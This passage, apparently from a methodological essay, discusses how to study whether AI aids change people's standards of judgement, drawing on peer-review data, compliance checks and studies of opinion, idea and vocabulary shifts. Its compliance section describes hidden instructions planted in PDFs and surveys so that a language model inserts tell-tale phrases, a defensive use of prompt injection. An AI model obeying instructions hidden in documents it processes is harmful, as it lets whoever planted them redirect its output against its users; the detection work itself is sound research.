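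The organiser can't tell from leniency alone which essays are better. Leniency may still be an effect of the aid, if using it made people more generous or less attentive. The spread of scores helps distinguish these, because a judge who gives every essay a 7 may be inattentive rather than generous.

Real results are often less clear-cut. In the first table, for example, both groups prefer aided essays, but by different amounts. Haverals and Martin found a statistically significant interaction of this kind. Their authorship labels swayed human and AI judges in the same direction, but swayed the AI judges more. A large interaction therefore does not necessarily mean that the two groups disagree about which work is better.

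An interaction of this kind can also come from differences in how the two groups use the scale. Suppose the aided judges spread their marks widely, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while the unaided judges stay close to the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Preferences of 1.4 and 0.4 then both equal two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the interaction disappears once the organiser puts the two groups on a common scale.

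*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams with and without AI, handles the same problem when it compares a human panel with a panel of AI models. It standardises each panel's scores before subtracting one from the other, which shows whether the AI panel scores some teams more generously than others. Because standardising gives both panels the same average, it hides whether one is more generous overall, so the study also analyses the raw scores. An organiser should do both, and could also ask each judge to choose the better of two essays, so that it doesn't matter how widely she spreads her scores. If the two groups put the essays in opposite orders, a stretched or shifted scale can't be the reason.

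### Why an interaction doesn't show whose standards are better

The same four averages could arise whether the aided judges, the unaided judges or neither group is right. In the invented example, the aided judges preferred the aided essays by 1.4 points and the unaided judges preferred them by 0.4. If the aided essays really are 1.4 points better, the aided judges are right and the unaided judges miss most of the improvement. If they are only 0.4 points better, the unaided judges are right and the aid has inflated its users' opinion of their work. If the true figure is 0.9, both groups are wrong by the same amount.

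Each case is plausible. The aid may have taught its users to check whether a writer answers the objection about pressure from relatives. They would then mark down unaided essays that skip it, while unaided judges might not notice the gap. Or it may have taught them to enjoy long, balanced lists, and they would mark down unaided essays for lacking them. Carroll and colleagues' point that corruption and education share a formal pattern applies to groups as well as individuals.

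Which group scores higher can depend on who grades the work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) randomly assigned caption writers to expect either ChatGPT or a human as their evaluator. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption using the same instructions. ChatGPT gave higher marks to the writers who expected a human, while the graduate students gave higher marks to those who expected ChatGPT. The paper notes that it had no true answer to compare the grades with, even for accuracy.

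The organiser needs evidence other than more scores from the same judges to decide between the two groups' standards. She can check a factual claim about the law against the statute. To check a judgement about reasoning, she can ask the judges to name the flaw that lowered a mark, then see whether the work contains it. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. Asking people who have worked both with and without the aid doesn't solve the problem here, because using the aid may have shaped their standards too.

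### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

The closest large real-world case is machine-learning conferences, where authors and reviewers both use language models. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Nobody had been assigned to use AI, so the researchers estimated from vocabulary which papers and reviews were AI-assisted.

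Their main analysis covers 74,414 pairs from ICLR in 2024 and 2025, where reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10. It adjusts for research area. For papers on causal reasoning, the area it uses as a baseline, the estimated average ratings are:

| Reviews | AI-assisted papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 4.81 | 5.40 |
| Other | 4.18 | 5.15 |

Both kinds of review rated AI-assisted papers lower. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than unassisted ones, by 0.25 points for other papers and 0.63 for AI-assisted papers. The difference between those two figures is the interaction, 0.376 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53). On its face, this is the pattern that shared standards would produce, since reviewers who use AI seem especially generous to papers written with it.

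But the four averages come from different papers. Suppose one AI-assisted paper deserves a 5 and another a 3. If an AI-assisted reviewer gets the better paper and an unaided reviewer gets the worse one, the AI-assisted reviewer will seem two points more lenient even if both judged perfectly.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean therefore examined 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, 405 of them AI-assisted. For each paper, they subtracted the ordinary rating from the AI-assisted one. The average gap was 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for the rest. The extra kindness had fallen from 0.376 to 0.096, with a p-value of 0.058, which is weak evidence that any remains. The test was one-sided, designed to detect only extra kindness, and a two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value.

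They attribute the remaining apparent preference for AI-assisted papers mainly to the quality of the papers. To measure quality, they set aside one ordinary review of each paper and grouped the papers by its rating. AI-assisted reviews rated the weakest group about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than ordinary reviews did, and the gap was close to zero for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. AI-assisted reviews could therefore seem to favour AI-assisted papers because they are more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not those papers were written with AI.

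Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, found with its own detector that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI-generated text received lower scores, so the weakness of AI-assisted papers doesn't seem to be the result of using one particular detection method. But low scores could partly reflect reviewers' dislike of AI prose, so neither analysis proves that the research itself was worse.

When Sharma, Joachims and Dean repeated the same-paper comparison within four quality groups, the extra kindness was 0.04, 0.08, −0.09 and 0.37 points, from the weakest papers to the strongest. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the last is based on only 29 AI-assisted papers. The average, weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers in each group, is about 0.05 points.

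Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. When they compared different papers within each quality group, the interaction was only about 0.1 for the weakest papers but about 0.5 for middling ones, where it was significant. Leniency towards weak papers wouldn't by itself explain why the interaction peaked among middling ones. The same-paper result deserves more trust, because this comparison again uses different papers and a single review is a poor measure of quality. But even in the same-paper result, AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers an extra 0.08 points for soundness on a four-point scale (p = 0.029).

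A small amount of real favouritism is therefore still possible. If the gap between the two kinds of review varies from paper to paper by about 1.5 points, 405 AI-assisted papers give a margin of roughly 0.15 either side of the 0.096. The original 0.376 would then be implausible, but an effect of 0.2 would still be possible.

Among accepted papers alone, the interaction was 0.134 and not significant, but its confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.39) included the original estimate, so this result does not rule out an interaction of that size. The reviewers' scores also helped decide which papers were accepted, and selecting papers by the scores under study can hide a difference that existed before selection.

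### Reviews written entirely by AI

The reviews discussed so far came from people who used AI to an unknown degree. Sharma, Joachims and Dean also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 ICLR 2025 papers, 60 of which were AI-assisted. GPT-4o rated AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.62 points higher. The extra 0.625 points for AI-assisted papers (p = 0.002) was more than six times the corresponding figure for people who used AI.

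GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, which could explain all of its apparent leniency toward AI-assisted papers. Suppose it gives every paper a 6.5, while human reviewers give one paper a 4 and another a 6. Its score is then 2.5 points above the human score for the first paper and 0.5 points above for the second, although it treated them identically. If AI-assisted papers receive low human ratings more often, GPT-4o will appear to favour them. Among accepted papers, where human ratings are higher and closer together, the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers was −0.04.

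Low-information scores are also less useful in practice. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* tested how well human and AI scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human and one AI review. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, average human scores ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and average AI scores did so about 71% of the time.

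People who review with AI evidently do something other than copy its rating. They may correct its leniency, ask it to be more critical, or use it only to expand notes they have already written. The aided judges in cross-judging should therefore be the participants themselves. Asking the aid to score the essays would be cheaper, but it would measure how the aid scores instead of the standards its users have absorbed.

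### What vocabulary can and can't detect

The whole analysis depends on sorting papers and reviews correctly. The detection method treats the words of a text as a mixture of two sources. If $P$ describes how often each word appears in human writing and $Q$ how often it appears in AI writing, the text's words follow

$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

The method finds the value of $\alpha$ that makes the observed words most likely. Sharma, Joachims and Dean counted a text as AI-assisted if $\alpha$ was above 0.15. The reference texts were computer-science abstracts from before November 2023 and AI paraphrases of them.

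This method can miss AI influence on a reviewer's verdict, which is the kind that matters most here. It will probably count a reviewer as unassisted if she asks a chatbot for its verdict and writes it up in her own words, but it may count her as AI-assisted if she reaches her own verdict and has a chatbot tidy her English. It could also misclassify someone who has picked up AI vocabulary from reading, and newer models may overuse different words.

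Random labelling errors shrink the interaction twice, once through the papers' labels and once through the reviews'. Suppose that a fifth of the papers under each label belong under the other one, and the same is true of the reviews. Each comparison then shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the interaction, which combines both, shrinks to 36%. A true extra kindness of 0.27 points would appear as about 0.10. The actual error rates are unknown, and errors related to quality could push the result either way. The same-paper comparison removes differences between papers, but it can't correct wrong labels. An organiser who hands out the aid herself has the large advantage of a record of who received it.

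### Designing the comparison

Reviewers who choose to use AI may already be more hurried or generous than those who don't. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) compared pairs of reviews, one AI-assisted and one not, that gave the same paper different scores. The AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference (p = 0.002). The paper's quality can't explain this, because both reviews in a pair were of the same paper, but differences between the reviewers might.

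*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, by Kim, Deng and colleagues, reports an ICML 2026 experiment that removed that possibility. The organisers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers, all willing to work under either policy, to a total ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. On 940 papers reviewed by both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Permission to use AI in these ways hardly changed how generous reviewers were, though many reviewers broke the rules, which weakens the comparison. The leniency that Russo and colleagues found may come from the kind of person who chooses AI, or from heavier uses than ICML allowed. The experiment can't give a causal estimate of the interaction, because the organisers randomised only the rules for reviewing, and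 authors had decided for themselves whether to write with AI.

In the running example, one random draw before anyone writes assigns each participant either to write and judge with the aid or to do both without it. An organiser who must work with existing essays can match them instead. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) paired 50 human-written and 50 AI-written essays on the same question, from applicants with similar recorded characteristics, and asked five admissions officers to rate them. Matching removes some obvious differences, but it can't balance unrecorded motivation or talent.

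Both groups of judges also need to score the same essays. With 200 participants, each could read ten essays by other people, five aided and five unaided, so that every essay receives five scores from aided judges and five from unaided judges. The interaction can't be calculated without both kinds of judge. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, for example, had an AI model rewrite 60 papers, and AI reviewers then scored them 0.45 points higher. The reviewers may have preferred AI prose, but the model had also seen an AI review of each paper before rewriting it, which could have raised the scores too. Human reviewers would have had to score the original and rewritten papers to show whether only AI reviewers had that preference.

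Judges should record their scores before they discuss the essays, and should not use the aid while reading. Suppose the two groups talk first and each moves 40% of the way towards the other's view. Aided judges' preference for aided essays falls from 1.4 to 1.0, and unaided judges' preference rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The interaction drops from 1.0 to 0.2, while the overall advantage of aided essays stays at 0.9. The organiser would see near agreement and miss the difference in standards that the study was meant to find. Discussion afterwards is useful for learning why the groups disagreed, as long as judges don't change their first scores.

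The study also needs enough essays and judges. If random noise in the scores were the only obstacle, detecting an interaction would take four times as many scores as detecting an equally large difference between the two kinds of essay. Even a large dataset can contain few pairs in which both sides used AI. Of the 74,414 paper-review pairs from ICLR, only 685 combined an AI-assisted paper with an AI-assisted review.

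Suppose each group has $J$ judges and $N$ essays, and every essay gets $k$ scores from each group of judges. The standard error of the interaction, which is the typical size of its random error, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{J} + \frac{2\omega^2}{N} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{kN}}$$

Here $\tau$ is how much judges within a group differ in their preference for aided work, $\omega$ is how much essays of the same kind differ in the gap between aided and unaided judges' scores, and $\sigma$ is the remaining noise in a single score. The table uses values of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.5. Its last column gives the interaction that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% threshold.

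| Design | Scores collected | Standard error | Detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 judges each read 10 of 200 essays | 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 200 judges all read the same 20 essays | 4,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 6 judges all read 200 essays | 1,200 | 0.69 | 1.9 |

Only the first design would reliably detect an interaction of 1.0. The second collects twice as many scores, but its ten essays of each kind may happen to suit one group of judges. The third has plenty of essays, but three people are too few to represent the taste of everyone who used the aid, and with so few judges the formula overstates the design's precision. It is therefore better to have every participant judge a few essays than to have a few judges read them all.

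## Keeping the unaided group unaided

The calculations for cross-judging assume that the unaided participants wrote and judged without AI. Blinded outside review also assumes that the unaided writers worked without AI, and its reviewers are asked not to use AI while they read. Keeping people unaided can go wrong in three ways. People may use AI after agreeing not to, people who dislike working without it may decline to join or drop out, and AI may get into the work without anyone deciding to use it.

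### Agreeing not to use AI, then using it

ICML 2026 had better conditions for a ban on LLM use than most studies will have. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that every reviewer under the total ban had chosen it or said they would accept either the ban or a permissive policy that allowed limited use. The organisers still caught 506 of these reviewers breaking the ban, in 795 reviews.

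The organisers looked for banned use of language models by hiding instructions in the papers. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added text to the PDF, invisible to a person but readable by a language model, that told the model to include both phrases in its review. When a review contained both, someone checked that the reviewer wasn't simply pointing out the hidden text. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban.

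The 795 reviews are a lower bound. The trap works only if a reviewer gives the PDF to a model, the model follows the instructions in it, and the reviewer leaves both phrases in the review. Like the vocabulary method, it misses a reviewer who rewords a chatbot's verdict. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, so careful rule-breakers could avoid it.

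Dudík and co-authors give two other measures, and the three disagree widely:

| Sign of AI use | Under the ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both hidden phrases appear | 1.5% of reviews | 2.9% of reviews |
| Reviewer reports using a language model in an anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers | 91.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram's detector does not class the review as human-written | 52% of reviews | 65% of reviews |

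The right-hand column shows that the hidden phrases detect little of the model use. Nine in ten of the surveyed reviewers with permission said they had used a model, but the phrases appeared in about 3% of that group's reviews. Much of this use was polishing, which doesn't require uploading the paper, so it can go undetected.

The survey figure for the ban is probably too low as well. The conference excluded people it had already caught, and only a small fraction of reviewers replied. Pangram's figure may be too high, since detectors often label human writing as AI-written if a model has polished it. The ban covered polishing too, but a polished review may still contain the reviewer's own judgment.

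These figures affect how to read ICML's randomised experiment. The conference compared reviewers, whose scores hardly differed, and also compared papers. Of the papers whose authors would accept either policy, it moved 1,686 at random to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. It accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews of permissive-policy papers were about 7% longer and area chairs rated them slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

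So changing the rule barely changed the verdicts. That helps anyone choosing a rule, but it doesn't show that AI use has no effect on judgment. Both groups included people who used AI, and papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were under the ban. The Pangram results suggest that the rule did change behaviour, so the lack of an effect isn't simply due to everyone ignoring it. But detected AI use differed by only 13 percentage points, so any effect on scores would be much smaller than in a comparison between reviewers who all used AI and reviewers who used none.

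Researchers can monitor participants more closely in an online study. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina solve a business problem, some with an AI assistant built into the page. The platform recorded when people left the page and saved a copy of each answer every minute. In the group without the assistant, 31% left the page despite instructions not to.

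Leaving the page is weak evidence of AI use, since 19% of the people with the assistant also left it. The researchers therefore looked for direct traces of AI, such as emojis or fragments of a chat, and found them for 6% of the unaided group. Another 7% left the page and had a sudden jump in word count, as people using the assistant did. This method would miss someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retyped it gradually.

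Discarding the suspected 13% would have left the unaided group slightly less educated than the aided one, because Cruces and colleagues suspected 15% of the more educated participants and 11% of the less educated. They instead compared everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to, which is called an intent-to-treat analysis. This understates the difference between using AI and having none, but it keeps the two groups comparable.

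### Refusing to work without AI

A study that bans AI can also lose people who take the ban seriously. ICML's organisers surveyed past reviewers before setting the rules, and about 40% of respondents said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The question was hypothetical, but something similar has since undermined a real experiment.

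In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why their AI evaluation organisation, METR, no longer trusts its main experiment on software developers. From August 2025, 57 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. In an earlier round, METR had found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new round, AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for ten returning developers and 4% for 47 new ones, though both margins of error included no effect.

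METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate how much time it saves. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If she withholds those four, the measured saving will be 10%. More random assignment can't correct this, because she withholds the tasks before they can be assigned. METR learned about such tasks only by asking developers.

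Some losses came after random assignment, so the records could show them. Several developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, so attachment to AI doesn't explain all the refusals.

In the running example, everyone answers the same question, so participants can't withhold the tasks they would most like help with. They can still leave, which can create a false result in cross-judging. Suppose the aid changes nobody's standards, but 40 of the 100 people in each group were heavy AI users before the study and prefer aided essays by 1.5 points, while everyone else prefers them by 0.5. If everyone stays, both groups prefer aided essays by 0.9, and the interaction is zero. But if 30 heavy users leave the unaided group when they learn that they must work without AI, the remaining 70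 people prefer aided essays by 0.64. This produces an interaction of about 0.26, which the organiser may mistake for self-ratification.

The organiser can prevent much of this by asking people to agree to work either with or without the aid before randomly assigning them. Anyone who refuses is then excluded before the groups are formed, so refusals don't make one group differ from the other. Researchers will learn less about heavy users, but they won't mistake the effect of refusals for a change in people's standards caused by the aid.

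METR has considered several redesigns. One is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which reduces the problem of withheld tasks but makes people more likely to refuse to take part. Another is to ask people about their productivity instead of measuring it. In a May 2026 questionnaire (METR, 2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew of earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains. A questionnaire like this would bring back the self-ratification that an organiser may be trying to avoid.

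A third option is to give everyone AI. The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. With this design, nobody has to work without AI, and it suits a task where a computer can measure the result. It is less suitable for the essay study because, if both models encourage long, balanced lists, both groups may come to like such lists, and cross-judging would show no interaction.

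### AI that enters unnoticed

Even a strict ban may not prevent all AI use. ICML exempted inadvertent use in web search and in spelling and grammar checkers. An unaided participant who looks up the law on assisted dying may read an AI-written summary above the search results without thinking of it as using AI.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. Its unaided group could search Google, but the researchers blocked major AI sites and turned off AI features in the search results. They accepted that students would not normally search this way. An organiser who allows ordinary search instead learns what the aid adds to the AI people already encounter. Either comparison can be useful.

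Online studies are especially hard to control. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of "LLM pollution". In partial mediation, a participant uses a language model for part of the task, perhaps to translate the question or improve her wording. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the whole study for her, from the consent form to the last answer. In spillover, people behave differently because of their experience or expectations of AI, even if the study involves no AI.

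Using AI for part of the work tends to make answers more fluent and more alike. If unaided participants do this, their essays may come to resemble the aided ones, and the organiser may conclude that the aid did little. Someone who uses AI only to translate her own argument may have kept her reasoning intact, so the organiser should ask what participants used AI for as well as whether they used it.

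Full delegation does more damage, particularly in cross-judging. If a judge in the unaided group hands her scoring to an agent, the organiser records the AI's preferences as an unaided person's. Identical answers from different participants are one warning sign, though an agent can vary its tone and take on a persona.

In a pilot that Rilla and colleagues ran on the recruitment site Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying doesn't prove AI use, but some of the answers were obviously machine-made. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting, added bot checks, and hid an instruction that led 16 participants to include the irrelevant word "hazelnut". Only two of those 16 also had suspicious scores on a bot check that ran in the background. A few other participants passed every check yet gave identical nonsensical answers. An organiser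 who relied on any one of these checks would have missed most of the cases that the others caught.

Spillover is harder to detect because activity logs will look normal. An unaided writer who fears that readers will suspect her of using AI might avoid tidy lists or leave her phrasing rough. This would exaggerate the difference between aided and unaided essays, whereas partial mediation reduces it. Spillover also includes habits from earlier AI use, which no rule about the study session can remove.

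Rilla and colleagues warn that efforts to prevent AI use can increase spillover by making people think about AI, but offer little direct evidence of how large the effect is in experiments. An organiser could measure part of this effect by giving a random half of the unaided group a prominent warning about AI detection and the other half a brief instruction to work alone. If blinded reviewers can tell the two sets of essays apart, the warning has changed how people write, either by discouraging AI use or by making them self-conscious.

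### What the remedies cost and miss

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised rooms | Staff time and travel | AI use before and after the session |
| Logged tools | Building the tool and protecting privacy | AI use on another device or account |
| Paid abstention | Payments that grow with the length of the study | People who won't accept the price, and undetected lapses |
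| Planted markers | Little money, some loss of trust | Anyone who rewords the output, and models that ignore the marker |
| Questions without penalties | A few minutes per person | False answers, forgetting and unnoticed use |

Supervision gives the strongest control for a short task. If 100 unaided participants write for two hours in groups of ten, the organiser needs 20 hours of supervised sessions, and about 20 more for the judging. In the running example, this would prevent the use of AI aids during the writing and judging, but not during the year between the first essay and the follow-up.

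Logged tools help more with the aided group. The logs show who used the aid and for what, which matters because 16% of the participants given an assistant in the study by Cruces and colleagues never used it during the task. Providing an approved tool may also make people less likely to use their own, but Dudík and co-authors note that it wouldn't ensure that reviewers used nothing else.

For longer periods, an organiser can pay people to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and found 1,250 who met their criteria, which included accepting $40 a week to give up AI assistants. They assigned 625 people to abstain for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers had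 to rely on participants' own reports to detect the use of other assistants on a phone.

Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% complied throughout. Of everyone assigned to that group, 70% finished and complied. Even among the people asked to stop for one day, 8% of those who finished lapsed. At the same rate of pay, having 100 people abstain for a year would cost $208,000, and people who accept two weeks might not accept 52.

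The payments may also have affected who stayed in the study. In the two-week group, 86% finished, compared with 74% in the one-day group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group only $5.71, which probably explains some of the difference. Paying both groups the same amount for completing the final survey might reduce it.

People who abstain from AI may talk to other people more. The two-week group reported more in-person interaction, and some participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI system. In the essay study, an unaided participant might discuss assisted dying with her family because she cannot discuss it with an AI. The comparison would then be partly between talking to an AI aid and talking to people. That may be fair, but the organiser should ask about those conversations before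 attributing the difference to the aid alone.

Planted markers and penalty-free questions are easy to add to almost any study. A marker provides firm evidence about a few people, while anonymous questions can reveal more careful use. The questions should come after participants know that their payment is safe, and should cover search summaries, translation tools and grammar tools separately. The organiser can link answers to essays with a code instead of a name, although people may then be less frank than in a fully anonymous survey.

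For the running example, supervised writing and judging sessions are probably worth the cost, but paying everyone to avoid AI for the intervening year probably isn't. The organiser could instead ask both groups every month about their AI use and accept that the follow-up compares people with different amounts of exposure.

### What to report about compliance and dropout

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to define compliance in measurable terms and to check that the unaided group did not use AI. A study of an AI aid should report:

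- which tools the unaided group could use, including search, translation and grammar checkers, and what counted as a violation;
- how many people declined to take part because they might have to work without AI, and whether they did so before or after the random draw;
- how many people in each group started, finished and left, with their reasons, their pay and their earlier AI use;
- how much AI use each check found in each group, with the results of different checks kept separate;
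- the results for everyone in their assigned group, before any analysis that leaves out suspected violators.

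## How an AI aid reaches people who are not using it

A participant in the unaided group can follow every rule and still have been influenced by AI. She may have drafted a letter with a chatbot last week, or she may never have used one but work with people who do. Reviewers can be influenced in the same ways. The organiser needs to know whether earlier AI use, or current exposure to AI through others, changes how people judge when they work without it. Most of the research has measured opinions, ideas or vocabulary, which are easier to measure than standards of judgment.

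### Opinions after writing with AI

The clearest experimental evidence concerns opinions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some wrote alone, while others saw autocomplete suggestions from an AI that the researchers had set to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the AI suggested continuing that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

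Participants then rated their own position from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side, or about an eighth of the full range. Even people who had accepted none of the suggestions shifted, so an essay can contain no AI text even though the AI has changed its writer's opinion.

Few of the people with the assistant suspected its influence, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their views. Pop-up warnings also failed in the study by Röttger and colleagues. An organiser therefore can't rely on asking reviewers whether AI has influenced them.

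Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some people the same suggestions as ordinary text. This moved their opinions less, which suggests that part of the influence came from building the AI's view into one's own argument. Reading alone can still have an effect. Röttger and colleagues measured readers' positions before and after they read a single paragraph and found AI-assisted paragraphs more persuasive.

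The researchers assigned the assistant at random, so it almost certainly caused the shift. But they measured opinions right after the writing, and an ordinary assistant may not push so consistently in one direction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that people's existing attitudes and limited attention have long made it hard to change their opinions lastingly, and that the effect of repeated conversations is still unknown.

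Repeated use could matter even if each session's effect is short-lived. Suppose one session shifts a person's view by half a point, half of any shift fades within a week, and the effects add up. A reviewer who used the assistant weekly would eventually be a full point from her original view just after each session and half a point from it just before the next. Nobody has shown that real effects add up in this way.

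### Ideas after the tool is withdrawn

Research on creativity has followed people for longer. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that brought 61 students into a laboratory for seven days. Each day the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and solved a product-design problem. Nobody had ChatGPT on the first or last day. On the five days between, 31 students had it and the other 30 did not. A month later, the researchers asked both groups to list uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

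The students with ChatGPT did better while they had it, according to raters who did not know the groups. Most of that advantage disappeared on day 7. The researchers also used a language model to measure how similar the students' answers were in meaning, where a higher number means more alike:

| Uses task | Unaided group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
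| Day 6, last day with ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Day 7, ChatGPT withdrawn | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's benefit disappeared but the sameness remained. However, the last two rows show a gap twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, when any lasting effect of five days of use should have faded. Some students may have kept using ChatGPT during the month, or the sponge may have produced an unusual result. The day 30 difference was statistically significant, but 31 people make 465 pairs, and each person appears in 30 of them. If the test treated the pairs as independent, it overstated the certainty.

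In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues tested 1,100 people over a much shorter time. In the first of two experiments, 460 people listed uses for three objects. Some had no help, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and some saw seven strategies based on a standard brainstorming checklist. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help.

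People who had seen ideas did about as well as those who had seen nothing. Those who had seen strategies produced less original ideas, and their ideas were more like one another's. In the second experiment, 640 people solved word puzzles, such as finding the word that links "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). People who had received AI guidance on how to approach such puzzles later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer on their own than people who had received no help (confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

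In this study, methods carried over more than specific content did. Users of a moral reasoning aid may similarly learn to list everyone affected, state an objection and finish with a qualified view, and they might come to expect this routine in other people's essays. But the delay in the study was one minute, and no participants received the same checklist from a human teacher, which might have had the same effect.

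De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) later pooled 61 results from 19 such studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found that people who created with AI produced slightly more similar work. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from AI-assisted work would exceed a random score from unassisted work about 59% of the time. The effect was larger for tasks with a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than for open-ended lists of an object's uses. An essay question on assisted dying is probably closer to the first kind.

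Most of these results concern work done with AI. For later unaided work, de Rooij and Biskjaer write only that the effect "may persist". The evidence for this comes from a small subset of the studies, and they told Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that it is preliminary. They also compare the effect to an older finding that seeing examples narrows people's later ideas, whoever supplies the examples. AI may differ mainly in giving similar examples to millions of people at once.

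### Words in unscripted speech

The experiments on opinions and ideas studied people who had used AI themselves. Researchers have studied vocabulary to find out whether AI's influence has spread through a culture. Written text is a poor source because a writer may have pasted a word from a chatbot, but in unscripted conversation the speaker has to produce the word herself.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 appeared in the podcasts. They used synonyms as a baseline, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". The AI-associated words became about 23% more common on average, while the synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Use of "surpass" more than doubled,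 but "crucial" and "realm", also associated with AI, became significantly less common.

The main objection, which Anderson and colleagues raise themselves, is that many of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT appeared. Language models may have learned to overuse them because people had started to like them. Comparing the periods before and after 2022 therefore can't separate AI's influence from a trend that would have continued anyway. Some words also have their own explanations, such as "align", which may have risen because podcast guests were talking about AI alignment.

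Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) address this objection in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, and they used an audio classifier to screen these for unscripted speech. They identified words typical of ChatGPT by having GPT models edit thousands of human texts and recording which words the models added most often.

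For each of these words, they then estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT. Their method, called synthetic control, takes a weighted average of other words:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j w_j\, y_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

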